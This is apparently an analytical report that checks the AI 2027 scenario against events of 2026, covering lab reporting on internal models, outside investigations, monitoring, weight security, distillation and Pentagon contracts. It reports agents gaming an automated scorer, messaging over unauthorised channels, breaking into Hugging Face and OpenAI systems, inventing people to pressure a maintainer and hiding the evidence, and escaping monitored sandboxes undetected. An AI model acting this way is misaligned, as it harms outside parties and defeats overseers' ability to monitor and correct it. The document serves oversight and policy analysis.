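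The federal bill would let officials demand code, training data and model weights. The remaining gap is that they have to know a model exists before they can ask for it.

Charnock and colleagues took on the practical question of what labs should report. They proposed a list of disclosures covering what internal models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who is in charge. Since companies would resist some of these, they picked out four to start with:

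- which worrying behaviours the lab monitors for, and what it plans to do if it sees them
- how the abilities of internal models differ from those of public ones
- what safeguards apply to internal models
- what share of changes to the lab's training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how

Under one proposal, labs would report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. They would publish a summary and give the sensitive details to regulators or auditors. The reports would include how long models work without human steering and what share of a lab's internal computing goes to these models.

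The companies' autumn figures overlap only partly with this list. OpenAI's data on interventions is relevant to how independently its agents work. But neither Claude's 26% nor the agents' 46% measures how many changes to the next model a person has checked. That number is probably the most useful item on the list for anyone worried about a model sabotaging its successor.

Charnock and colleagues admit that outsiders would struggle to verify the reports, but think that labs have only weak incentives to mislead, since a written record could later embarrass them. This seems too optimistic for a company that is selling shares or racing a rival. Weak incentives to mislead also don't prevent a report from being honest but badly argued, which is closer to what METR found in Anthropic's February report.

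### Selling the best models and using them in-house

Stix and colleagues expected that labs might cut back on outside releases to gain an advantage over competitors, and might use some advanced systems only internally for as long as those systems ran. AI 2027 has OpenBrain do this from January 2027. But in 2026 the labs were selling more than ever. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that revenue at the frontier companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold.

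This doesn't count against AI 2027, because OpenBrain does the same in 2026. Todd points out that sales also support research, since revenue pays for more computing power. Anthropic and OpenAI both fit this part of the story well, but they fit the picture of a lab that reserves its best model for research much less well. Anthropic had Mythos Preview to itself for six weeks before sharing it, and the autumn's unreleased models are known mainly for mathematics.

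FutureSearch doubts that many labs would put most of their resources into AI for their own use, which is harder to settle. Revenue growth shows that products matter a great deal to these companies, but a lab can earn more every month and still give most of its new chips to its researchers. Figures on how labs divide their computing power between internal use and customers would be much better evidence, and Anthropic has proposed that labs publish them.

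When OpenAI limited work on its Astra model in August, training work on its other models grew by 17% within a week and took up about 85% of the computing power this freed. The company could have used it to serve customers instead, so the shift is a small clue that it gave priority to training.

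## Outside investigations: what evaluators with access found

In 2026 a few outside investigators saw more than the labs' own reports. In the most revealing cases, they got this access because something had gone wrong during a test.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face. On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research investigate. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits and published their findings on 26 August.

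OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found an unauthorised way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of its exercises are impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents stuck on one of these looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. Around 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their task and joined anyway.

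About 5% of the agents involved were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. The other 95% or so were copies of what OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal model". The split may partly reflect how many copies of each model OpenAI was running, so it doesn't show that the internal model was much more likely to misbehave.

For a comparison with AI 2027, the most important question is what OpenAI used this model for. The first of the investigation's seven agreed questions was whether the models involved were deployed internally or used only for testing. OpenAI answered that this was a research model not intended for production, and it redacted some of the context about how it had trained and used the model. The investigation did not cover whether the model might have helped train later products, for instance by generating data for them. OpenAI also said that after the incident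 it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted it from research access. This suggests that researchers could use the model before the incident, which is some evidence of internal use but doesn't show how extensive that use was.

OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI said it chose the first date because a model first gained administrator access that day to the system the agents later used for messages, but the investigators couldn't check this. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its planned fixes were also out of scope.

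Within those limits, the investigators had unusually good access. They read about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and they questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. The investigators had planned a single two-day visit, with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. OpenAI invited them back twice, and on the third visit it supplied a much broader set after they pointed out what was missing. They took no payment, but they used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

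Wijk and colleagues needed that access because many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating, do most of the reading. They caught it making mistakes and accepting other agents' excuses too readily, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. The headline counts are probably accurate because the message records support them, but the account of the agents' motives is less certain.

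### What OpenAI said itself

OpenAI's account covers a longer period. In a presentation at the Black Hat security conference in August, the company disclosed that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. It also said that agents had continued to compromise OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July.

OpenAI admitted to more than the investigators could examine, so it's hard to accuse the company of using the narrow scope to hide the rest. But the public has only OpenAI's word about the break-in to its own systems, the part that matters most to the security of its research. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's final report before publication, and confirming its claims wasn't part of their job.

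The scope also left out several things METR had wanted. The day before the agreement, METR published a proposal asking that investigations cover whether agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that METR also wanted investigators to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's fixes would work. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months, but said narrower initial investigations could give the public basic facts sooner.

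### UK AISI's own incident

On 28 July, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. The institute had run a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models. It had switched off the filters that developers put on their models, which it can do as a trusted tester, and had deliberately given the agents internet access.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to put pressure on the maintainer, who refused the code. When someone challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. UK AISI stopped the runs within an hour and found no resulting harm.

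The figures imply that about 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs went wrong, compared with 1 of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs. The runs weren't independent, which makes this gap weaker evidence of a difference between the two labs' models. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind. Some instructions were faulty and led agents to think the exercise had no legitimate solution, though agents misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions too.

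In August, the institute couldn't tell how far the agent had thought it was in a fictional scenario. It returned to the question in October with *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which replayed the situation. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person didn't lower the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may be because they thought they were in a test.

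### Anthropic's two accounts

Anthropic had been investigating incidents in its own tests, and on 30 July it reported three cases in which Claude models had got into real computer systems (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). By 9 September there were four. One outside partner had built all four tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet.

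Anthropic's September assessment describes a search for more cases. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real, but found no attempt at concealment.

In October, Anthropic assessed the UK AISI incident and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The two verdicts are consistent, since inventing people and then hiding the evidence is different from intruding into a system the agent takes for a simulation. Still, the harsher verdict concerns the only one of the five incidents in which an outside body ran the test and published the first account. Five cases are too few to show that Anthropic judges incidents in its own tests more leniently,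 but they are a good reason to want outside tests.

Telling Mythos 5 that its target was real made no difference, at least in the scenario UK AISI replayed. This result also weakens the most reassuring reading of the September account, that the models would have stopped if they had known the systems were real.

### Models that are harder to watch

OpenAI's policy for internal use relies partly on close monitoring, which usually means that a second AI model reviews an agent's actions and written reasoning. *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AISI study by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that drew on 25 interviews with experts, warned in May that such monitoring could get harder. By December the institute had results from testing models before release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make monitoring work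 are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

One such property is that models need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved competition problems without doing so, including ones that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The previous record was for problems that would take about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning is less useful if the model can solve such hard problems without writing anything down.

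The institute also had models try to get out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. But it refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

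These tests can't establish how well the labs' own monitoring works. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) notes that in 96% of cases in one pre-release test, the same model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A clean result from such a test is therefore weak evidence about how the model behaves in ordinary use.

### Was London in the dark?

In AI 2027, UK AISI does not know about OpenBrain's internal models in May 2027 because the company's promise to share models covers only external deployment. The real arrangements leave room for companies to withhold internal models in the same way. CEPA, a policy think tank, reports that OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have agreed to share frontier models with AISI for evaluation before deployment. AISI describes its access similarly, but adds that close collaboration also gives it a privileged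 view of how companies develop their models. Neither description specifies whether internal use counts as deployment.

| Model | UK AISI's access | Who else could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Tested a version from before release | The public, later |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Published tests after the April announcement | Vetted partners |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Tested in July, after launch | Vetted partners |
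| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Tested a version from before release | Launched in November |
| DERWENT, a codename | Tested by December | Unknown, because the institute hasn't disclosed the developer |
| OpenAI's highly persistent internal model | No public sign of any | Only OpenAI |
| Claude version behind the Riemann proof | No public sign of any | Only Anthropic |

No public evidence shows that the institute has tested a model its developer never meant to release. DERWENT could be one, but it could just as easily be a product awaiting launch. Mythos Preview comes closest among the named models, but its restricted release was external deployment even by OpenBrain's definition. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the institute found it a step up from earlier models at hacking, but the results don't show whether the institute had the model before Anthropic's partners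 did.

The institute studies internal use by simulating it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in a simulated AI lab. They found no confirmed sabotage. Such tests provide useful information about a model, but they can't show what a lab is doing with an unreleased one.

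The loophole exists, and at least two models that the institute isn't known to have tested could fall under it. But the scenario's result hasn't followed, because Anthropic in particular has kept releasing new models every few months and the institute has tested several of them. It would follow if a lab kept two generations in-house, as OpenBrain does. The scenario doesn't predict this result until May 2027.

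An incident of its own also disrupted the institute's work in 2026. It paused its highest-risk hacking tests and resumed most of its evaluations only around 1 October, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 during the pause. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, cites reports in The Telegraph that the White House had decided to block British officials from testing advanced US models and then reversed the decision in October. In AI 2027, the White House similarly controls what its closest intelligence allies see by August 2027, when it finally gives them limited access to Agent-3. The scenario was right that Britain's access was fragile, but in 2026 the clearest threat to it came from the US government, not from a lab's definition of deployment.

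### Access by invitation

None of these evaluators could demand access. METR investigated OpenAI on terms that let the company redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. Wijk and colleagues negotiated wording to mark important redactions, and they stand by their conclusions. But they admit that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators again affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. Any evaluator who hopes to be invited back would face the same problem.

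Labs sometimes invite outside evaluators even when there has been no accident. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all backed METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May. According to SuanNi's summary in *Can AI Go Rogue?*, the report found that agents could secretly start limited "rogue deployments", in which they run without their company's permission, but that these would not last under a thorough investigation.

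In September, the chair of a House of Commons committee wrote to the AI minister about the Hugging Face attack. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) accepts that risks now arise earlier, while labs are still developing a model, but says AISI isn't trying to impose requirements on them. A court may achieve more, since California sued OpenAI over the attack in November.

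OpenAI may have described its highly persistent internal model in one of the confidential summaries that California requires, but the public would have had no way of knowing. Outsiders learned about the model because copies of it attacked another company.

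## Security standards and the record of theft

AI 2027 puts the security of OpenBrain's model weights at SL2 on RAND's scale in early 2026 and at SL3, the first level that covers criminal gangs and insiders, by mid-2026. No outside auditor seems to have published a rating of a real lab on that scale. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, judged in August that Anthropic and OpenAI fell short of SL3. The remaining evidence is the companies' own standards and the thefts and leaks that have become public.

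The labs' starting level of security is uncertain. Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, guessed in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, that most labs were between SL2 and SL3. In April 2025 Dean judged that OpenAI and Anthropic had been at SL2 in December 2024, because so many employees could access the weights in their daily work. How far a lab protects itself against its own staff is also the main problem in comparing Anthropic's standard with RAND's.

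### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASL) match protections to what a model can do, while RAND's levels are based on the attacker, so ASL-3 is not equivalent to SL3. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections when it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, a month after AI 2027 came out. It did so because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Filters on Anthropic's servers block some of this help, but someone who steals the weights can run the model without them.

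Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of more than 100 new security controls. An employee who needs access to the model weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires after a set time. Staff computers run only approved software. Changes to the most sensitive code need extra review.

The most unusual control is an egress limit, which caps how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It works because models are so large. Copying two terabytes, Dean's figure for a frontier model, would take about 27 minutes over a 10-gigabit connection. To stretch that to two months, the lab would have to hold outgoing data to about 0.4 megabytes per second, which is slower than most home internet connections. The theft in AI 2027 takes less than two hours, so a limit that strict would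 make it take more than 700 times as long and give the company weeks to notice.

Anthropic's limits on outgoing data weren't that strict in May 2025. The company called them preliminary and expected them to become low enough "over time". Strict limits are difficult because a lab's servers also have to send out a lot of legitimate data. Anthropic said that setting up the limits had forced it to find out how data was leaving its systems.

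Dean had named this measure as the main challenge in reaching SL3 and expected US companies to adopt it in 2026 to protect a growing lead over China in AI research. Anthropic did start using it, but earlier than he predicted. Its stated reason was the risk that a thief would use the model to make weapons, so Dean was probably wrong about its motive.

Anthropic also matched the scenario on a small detail, the share of employees who work on security. That share is about 5% at OpenBrain, and Anthropic reported 5.2%, near the bottom of the 5–10% range it had set itself. OpenBrain's security staff mostly can't introduce policies that slow research. Anthropic's had more power than that, since getting a second person's approval takes time, but the company said its new code reviews hadn't significantly slowed its engineers.

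### Who the standard was meant to stop

ASL-3 covers attacks by criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, most employees, and state programmes that target many organisations at once with ordinary techniques. It doesn't cover attacks by state programmes that single out Anthropic, or by roughly ten non-state groups with state-level resources. RAND's SL3 doesn't cover serious state attacks either, so the two standards are similar in this respect.

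They differ on insiders. On 14 May 2025, about a week before it launched Claude Opus 4, Anthropic changed a footnote in its safety framework to exclude all sophisticated insiders. The footnote had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access, so the term covers people with no special skill.

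Anthropic called this a minor revision, but it matters a good deal for the comparison with AI 2027. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop an insider with real access, and Dean thought that insiders were what kept the labs at SL2. Anthropic's 2025 standard, as Anthropic itself described it, therefore fell short of SL3 on the point Dean cared about most. The rule requiring a second person's approval still applies to the employees left out of scope and may stop many of them, but Anthropic no longer had to show that it would.

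Outsiders checked parts of the system, and their audits of an early design led to improvements. Anthropic also holds several general security certifications that required audits. These certifications show that a company has sensible controls and follows them. Unlike a rating on RAND's scale, they don't indicate whether ten professionals with $1 million could steal the weights.

### Anthropic's later promises

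Until February 2026, Anthropic's framework committed it to reduce the risks from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other labs did. Anthropic then rewrote the framework and separated its own plans from its stricter recommendations for the whole industry. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once AI can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, but Anthropic doesn't promise to reach that level on its own.

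Anthropic argues that if a careful lab stops to build defences while others carry on, the labs with the weakest protections will set the pace. Aschenbrenner used almost the same reasoning in 2024 to explain why labs wouldn't secure themselves voluntarily. Anthropic says it will follow the stricter standard when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing so too.

SL4 also looks too low for the recommendation's purpose. Labs should be able to argue that stolen weights wouldn't help even teams backed by the strongest states to cause a catastrophe. But SL4 covers only the standard operations of such states, and a model that can automate AI research would presumably be a top-priority target, which calls for SL5 on RAND's scale.

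Anthropic may already be close to the point where the recommendation applies. One way to reach that point is for AI progress to run at double its earlier rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. METR's rough October estimate for Anthropic fits that description, although METR's baseline differs slightly from the policy's and Anthropic's own judgement in August was lower.

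Anthropic publishes a security roadmap, whose goals it describes as ambitious but not as hard commitments. The largest goal is to make its internal systems broadly more secure against people trying to steal or tamper with models. Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027. In October 2026 it added physical security for data centres to this goal, because it is building more of its own.

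Anthropic has wavered on a more drastic measure, running its work on networks cut off from the internet. It planned a small prototype to measure how much this would slow staff down. In May 2026 it postponed the first phase from May to September to free people for broader security hardening, and said it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". According to its *Previous goals*, by October it had built prototype environments and planned to isolate some systems that run finished models in the near future. It had done little on the corresponding physical security, and running a finished model in isolation is easier than moving a whole research staff onto isolated networks.

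A second project checks that Claude's answers come from the weights Anthropic thinks it is running. This protects against an attacker who secretly alters a model, but not against theft.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's changes are known mostly from the press. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had tightened its security after DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, released a rival model that OpenAI believed was copied from its own. OpenAI reportedly kept some technology on computers without an internet connection, put fingerprint scanners on some rooms and allowed only approved outgoing connections. It also limited which employees could know about sensitive projects, so staff working on one model had to check whether a colleague was cleared before discussing it.

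The last of these is the most interesting for AI 2027, because Dean expected no significant change in office or staff security through 2026. If the report is right, he was wrong about OpenAI within three months of publishing. His prediction that algorithmic secrets would remain exposed could still hold, because a rule about who may discuss a project works only if people follow it.

OpenAI also failed to contain its own agents, which had compromised company infrastructure by July 2026. There is no sign that these agents took any model weights, but an AI agent with a working login is in much the same position as a human insider.

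Google DeepMind is unusual in using RAND's scale directly. In its safety framework of February 2025, it recommended security of about SL3 for models that could substantially speed up AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it entirely. These recommendations are addressed partly to the whole industry and don't show that Google has reached either level. Dean's guess that Google might have been at SL3 in late 2024 is still unconfirmed.

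### Protecting knowledge

The labs' published standards mostly cover model weights. ASL-3 is explicitly limited to them, though Anthropic says it protects its other intellectual property separately. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied how to protect algorithmic secrets as well, and identified 44 ways these could leak. The experts they consulted thought human approaches, such as recruiting an employee, were highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. Secrets can also leak without an attacker, for example when a researcher talks too freely at a conference.

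Theft of AI labs' methods matters because better methods substitute for chips. Between 2012 and 2023, algorithmic improvements halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, stealing a year's worth of improvements would be equivalent to multiplying the thief's supply of chips by about 2.8 (2 to the power of 12/8).

RAND's lower security levels for secrets consist mostly of good corporate practice, and the third adds programmes to catch disloyal insiders. Under the top two, researchers might work in shielded rooms that leak no electronic signals, pass government-style background checks and accept limits on whom they talk to and where they travel. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that some of these measures may be impossible without the government's help. They also expect protecting secrets to hurt productivity more than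 protecting weights does, since weights can sit on a guarded server while the staff get on with their work. This fits AI 2027, in which OpenBrain limits its secrets to 200 people only after AI has taken over much of the research.

### What people have taken

Thefts and leaks at AI companies are fairly common, but most of them involved something less valuable than weights.

| What people took | Known or alleged cases | What they could do with it |
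|---|---|---|
| Weights of a frontier lab's best model | None publicly confirmed | Run the model without safeguards |
| Research and engineering secrets | Google, 2022–23; OpenAI, 2023; xAI's allegation, 2025 | Improve their own chips, software or models |
| Product source code | Anthropic's Claude Code, March 2026 | See how the product works, but not run Claude |
| Access to a model | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Use the model until the company shuts them out |
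| A model's answers | Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, since late 2024 | Train a model to imitate the original |

No theft of a frontier lab's closed weights is publicly known as of early December 2026. The best-known leak involved weights that Meta had chosen to share with researchers. Meta began giving its LLaMA model to approved researchers in late February 2023, and by early March the weights were circulating online.

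The clearest theft of secrets was at Google, where an engineer named Linwei Ding copied confidential files to a personal account for about a year from May 2022. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them together. Google didn't catch him until late 2023, and in January 2026 a federal jury convicted him of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. His case is the closest on record to the leaks to China that Aschenbrenner predicted, but the theft came before his prediction, and the files were more about hardware and infrastructure than about how to train a better model.

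In August 2025, xAI accused a former engineer of taking confidential files about its Grok model before accepting a job at OpenAI. It then sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had hired xAI staff to get xAI's secrets. OpenAI denied this. A judge dismissed the first version of the complaint in February 2026 but let xAI amend it. Whether or not the allegations are true, secrets probably usually pass between US labs legally, through researchers who change jobs and take with them what they remember.

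At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published about half a million lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. This was embarrassing for a company that sells security tools, but the code governs how the product uses the model and contains no weights.

### How outsiders got into Mythos

The Mythos case is more informative about security levels, because Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general use. A small group in a private online forum got access on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model, according to a SiliconANGLE (2026) report two weeks later that cited Bloomberg. The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

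According to Fortune (2026), one member of the group worked for a contractor to Anthropic. The group used this person's access and guessed where Anthropic would have put the model, based on information about Anthropic's habits that other hackers had stolen from Mercor, a start-up that supplies training for AI. The group reportedly didn't use Mythos for attacks, and it still had access when the story came out. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems.

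The members, a handful of enthusiasts with one contractor's login, reached a model meant for about 50 vetted organisations and kept using it for two weeks. They could query the model, but there is no evidence that they could copy it, so the incident doesn't show that the security of Anthropic's weights was below SL3. The ASL-3 standard requires partners to have security equivalent to Anthropic's own, and that requirement apparently wasn't met here.

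Ladish had described a similar weakness in his 2024 talk, with the theft of designs for the F-35 fighter as his example. The Chinese attackers began with less secure contractors and worked their way in. In AI 2027, China's theft also starts with someone who already has a login. The Mythos group took the same first step on a small scale, without a state's backing.

### Copying through queries

The largest losses on record are of model answers taken through distillation, where a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains a weaker model on its answers. Labs routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. The practice is illicit when a competitor does it against the owner's terms.

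Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese labs of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the labs used resellers that spread the questions over many accounts and mixed them with ordinary customers' traffic. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The average was only about 700 exchanges per account, so a single account can look like it belongs to a legitimate frequent user.

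DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning that could have led to an answer, which is useful for training a model to reason, and had it grade other answers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Anthropic has an interest in this story because it supports limits on selling advanced chips to China, and it argued in the same post that the copying strengthened the case for them. But others have made similar accusations. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" copying in April.

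In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI in addition to the three in Anthropic's February post. Anthropic had accused Alibaba separately. According to CyberScoop, the agencies described copying as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. They said the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, but didn't say it had directed them. A Chinese embassy spokesman rejected the accusations. The agencies presumably got much of their information from the US labs, so the advisory isn't fully independent support for Anthropic's account.

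RAND's scale doesn't measure this kind of loss. A lab could protect its weights at SL5, and rivals could still collect its model's answers because the lab sells them. AI 2027 also gives little weight to this kind of copying. In the story, China lags mainly because export controls leave it short of chips, and it narrows the gap by stealing a model. In reality, a Chinese lab in 2026 could learn a good deal from Claude for the price of many subscriptions, which made the far riskier theft of weights less necessary.

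That could change if labs withhold their best models for longer. Competitors can't copy an unreleased model by asking it millions of questions, so stealing the weights becomes one of the few ways to get its abilities, and therefore more tempting. In the scenario, too, China steals a model that OpenBrain has never released.

### Why silence proves little

A company can only report a theft it has noticed. Ladish argued that most state attacks are never detected, on the grounds that most of the targets named in leaked NSA records don't match any publicly known breach. Ding's copying went on for about a year at Google, which has one of the best security teams in the industry.

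A company that detects a breach may not disclose it. In early 2023, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work and took details about the design of its technology. OpenAI told employees that April but didn't tell the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual and no customer data was involved. The New York Times revealed the incident in July 2024. Similarly, the public learned about the Mythos group from Bloomberg rather than from Anthropic.

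The law doesn't close this gap. Under California's SB 53, a lab must report stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, and the report goes to the state, not the public. A spy service that secretly copied a model would probably hurt nobody for months. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a broader rule that would make any unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights out of a company a reportable incident. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so federal rules also require it to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of judging it material to investors, although the government can delay disclosure for national security.

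How much silence proves depends on who the thief would be. Suppose there was a 10% chance that criminals had stolen a lab's weights in 2026, and an 80% chance that the public would have heard by now if they had, because criminals usually want a ransom or a buyer. After hearing nothing, the chance of such a theft falls to about 2%. Now suppose the thief would have been a state, and that the public would have heard only 10% of the time. The chance falls from 10% to about 9%. (All these numbers are invented.)

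So the clean record is moderately good evidence that no criminal group stole a leading lab's weights in 2026. SL3 should prevent that kind of theft, but it may be that no competent group tried. The record provides almost no evidence about whether China stole any. AI 2027 doesn't mention a public announcement after the theft it predicts for February 2027, so a real theft could happen on that schedule without the public finding out.

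### Do labs slow down for security?

Aschenbrenner and AI 2027 both assume that labs won't accept security measures that slow their research. Anthropic offered a counterexample in November 2026, when a spokesperson told Mills that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us" and pointed to delays in pre-training a recent model that had allowed more time for security.

The statement would be strong evidence if Anthropic had named the model and said how long the delay lasted. A week's delay would have cost the company little if its chips were doing other work, while three months with idle chips would have been very expensive. It is also unclear whether the extra security was meant to prevent theft or to stop the model from escaping. Anthropic also had a strong reason to mention a sacrifice, because it was responding to an article in which its own employees worried that executives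 would put profit before safety.

OpenAI's slowdown in the summer is better documented. The company paused some training and restricted work on its Astra model, but it did so after its agents had broken into other systems, and much of the freed computing power went to training other models. Neither case shows a lab giving up research time purely because a foreign government might steal its weights.

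Anthropic's roadmap is probably a better guide to how the company weighs security against research productivity in normal times. The company is willing to commit staff and money to security, and has delayed other projects to do so. It is much more reluctant to cut its researchers off from the internet, and it built a prototype largely to find out how much that would reduce their productivity. Its security staff clearly have more influence than OpenBrain's do in early 2026, but not enough to impose the measures that RAND associates with the highest security levels.

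### What falls due in 2027

The forecast that labs would reach SL3 by mid-2026 remains unresolved. Based on public evidence, Anthropic comes closest to SL3, mainly because of its egress limits, but its stated standard doesn't cover insiders with access to weights, whom SL3 is supposed to stop. There is too little information to judge OpenAI or Google.

The scenario doesn't predict a successful Chinese theft until early 2027. The security workshop participants Dean polled strongly expected some state to steal a frontier US model before 2030, so many of them would presumably consider the theft likely but the date early. In the scenario, OpenBrain moves to SL4 after the theft. Dean expected the move from SL3 to SL5 to take about 12 months, even if the government made it a top priority.

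Anthropic's schedule leaves an awkward gap. The company thinks its systems could plausibly automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, the point at which it recommends SL4 for the industry. Its main programme of security improvements is due by 1 July.

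## Contracts, orders and court rulings: government involvement with the labs

In AI 2027, the US government and OpenBrain draw closer from late 2026 onwards, and the government tightens its control after China steals a model. The real government got involved earlier and was much less friendly, at least to Anthropic. In the first half of 2026, it tried to cut the company off from federal business, then issued an order that took two of its models off the market for almost three weeks. Nobody had publicly reported a theft of a frontier lab's weights.

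### Contracts before the forecast date

In the scenario, the Pentagon "quietly begins contracting" with OpenBrain in late 2026. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 14 July 2025, each with a ceiling of $200 million. That is about 15 months earlier than in the scenario, if "late 2026" starts in October. The Pentagon also made the awards public and gave four rivals the same terms rather than picking a leader. Because the $200 million is a ceiling, it doesn't show how much work the Pentagon ordered.

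Military use of these models began before the contracts. Neither side disputes the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's later lawsuit. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. AI 2027 came out a month later, so what it forecast had arguably already happened, unless one counts only direct contracts.

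Anthropic also held a Top Secret facility clearance, which it got after 18 months of vetting. A facility clearance lets a company take on classified projects. It is a much smaller measure than the individual clearances that OpenBrain's staff need.

The scenario correctly predicted that the military would want these models, but it got the timing wrong. It was also roughly right about the kind of work, since by January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

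### Two limits on use

Anthropic's terms still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but these limits were purely contractual. Claude Gov records risk scores for requests, but Anthropic can't see them, and the monitoring can't interfere with what the model does. Anthropic would have had no direct way to tell if the Pentagon had broken the terms.

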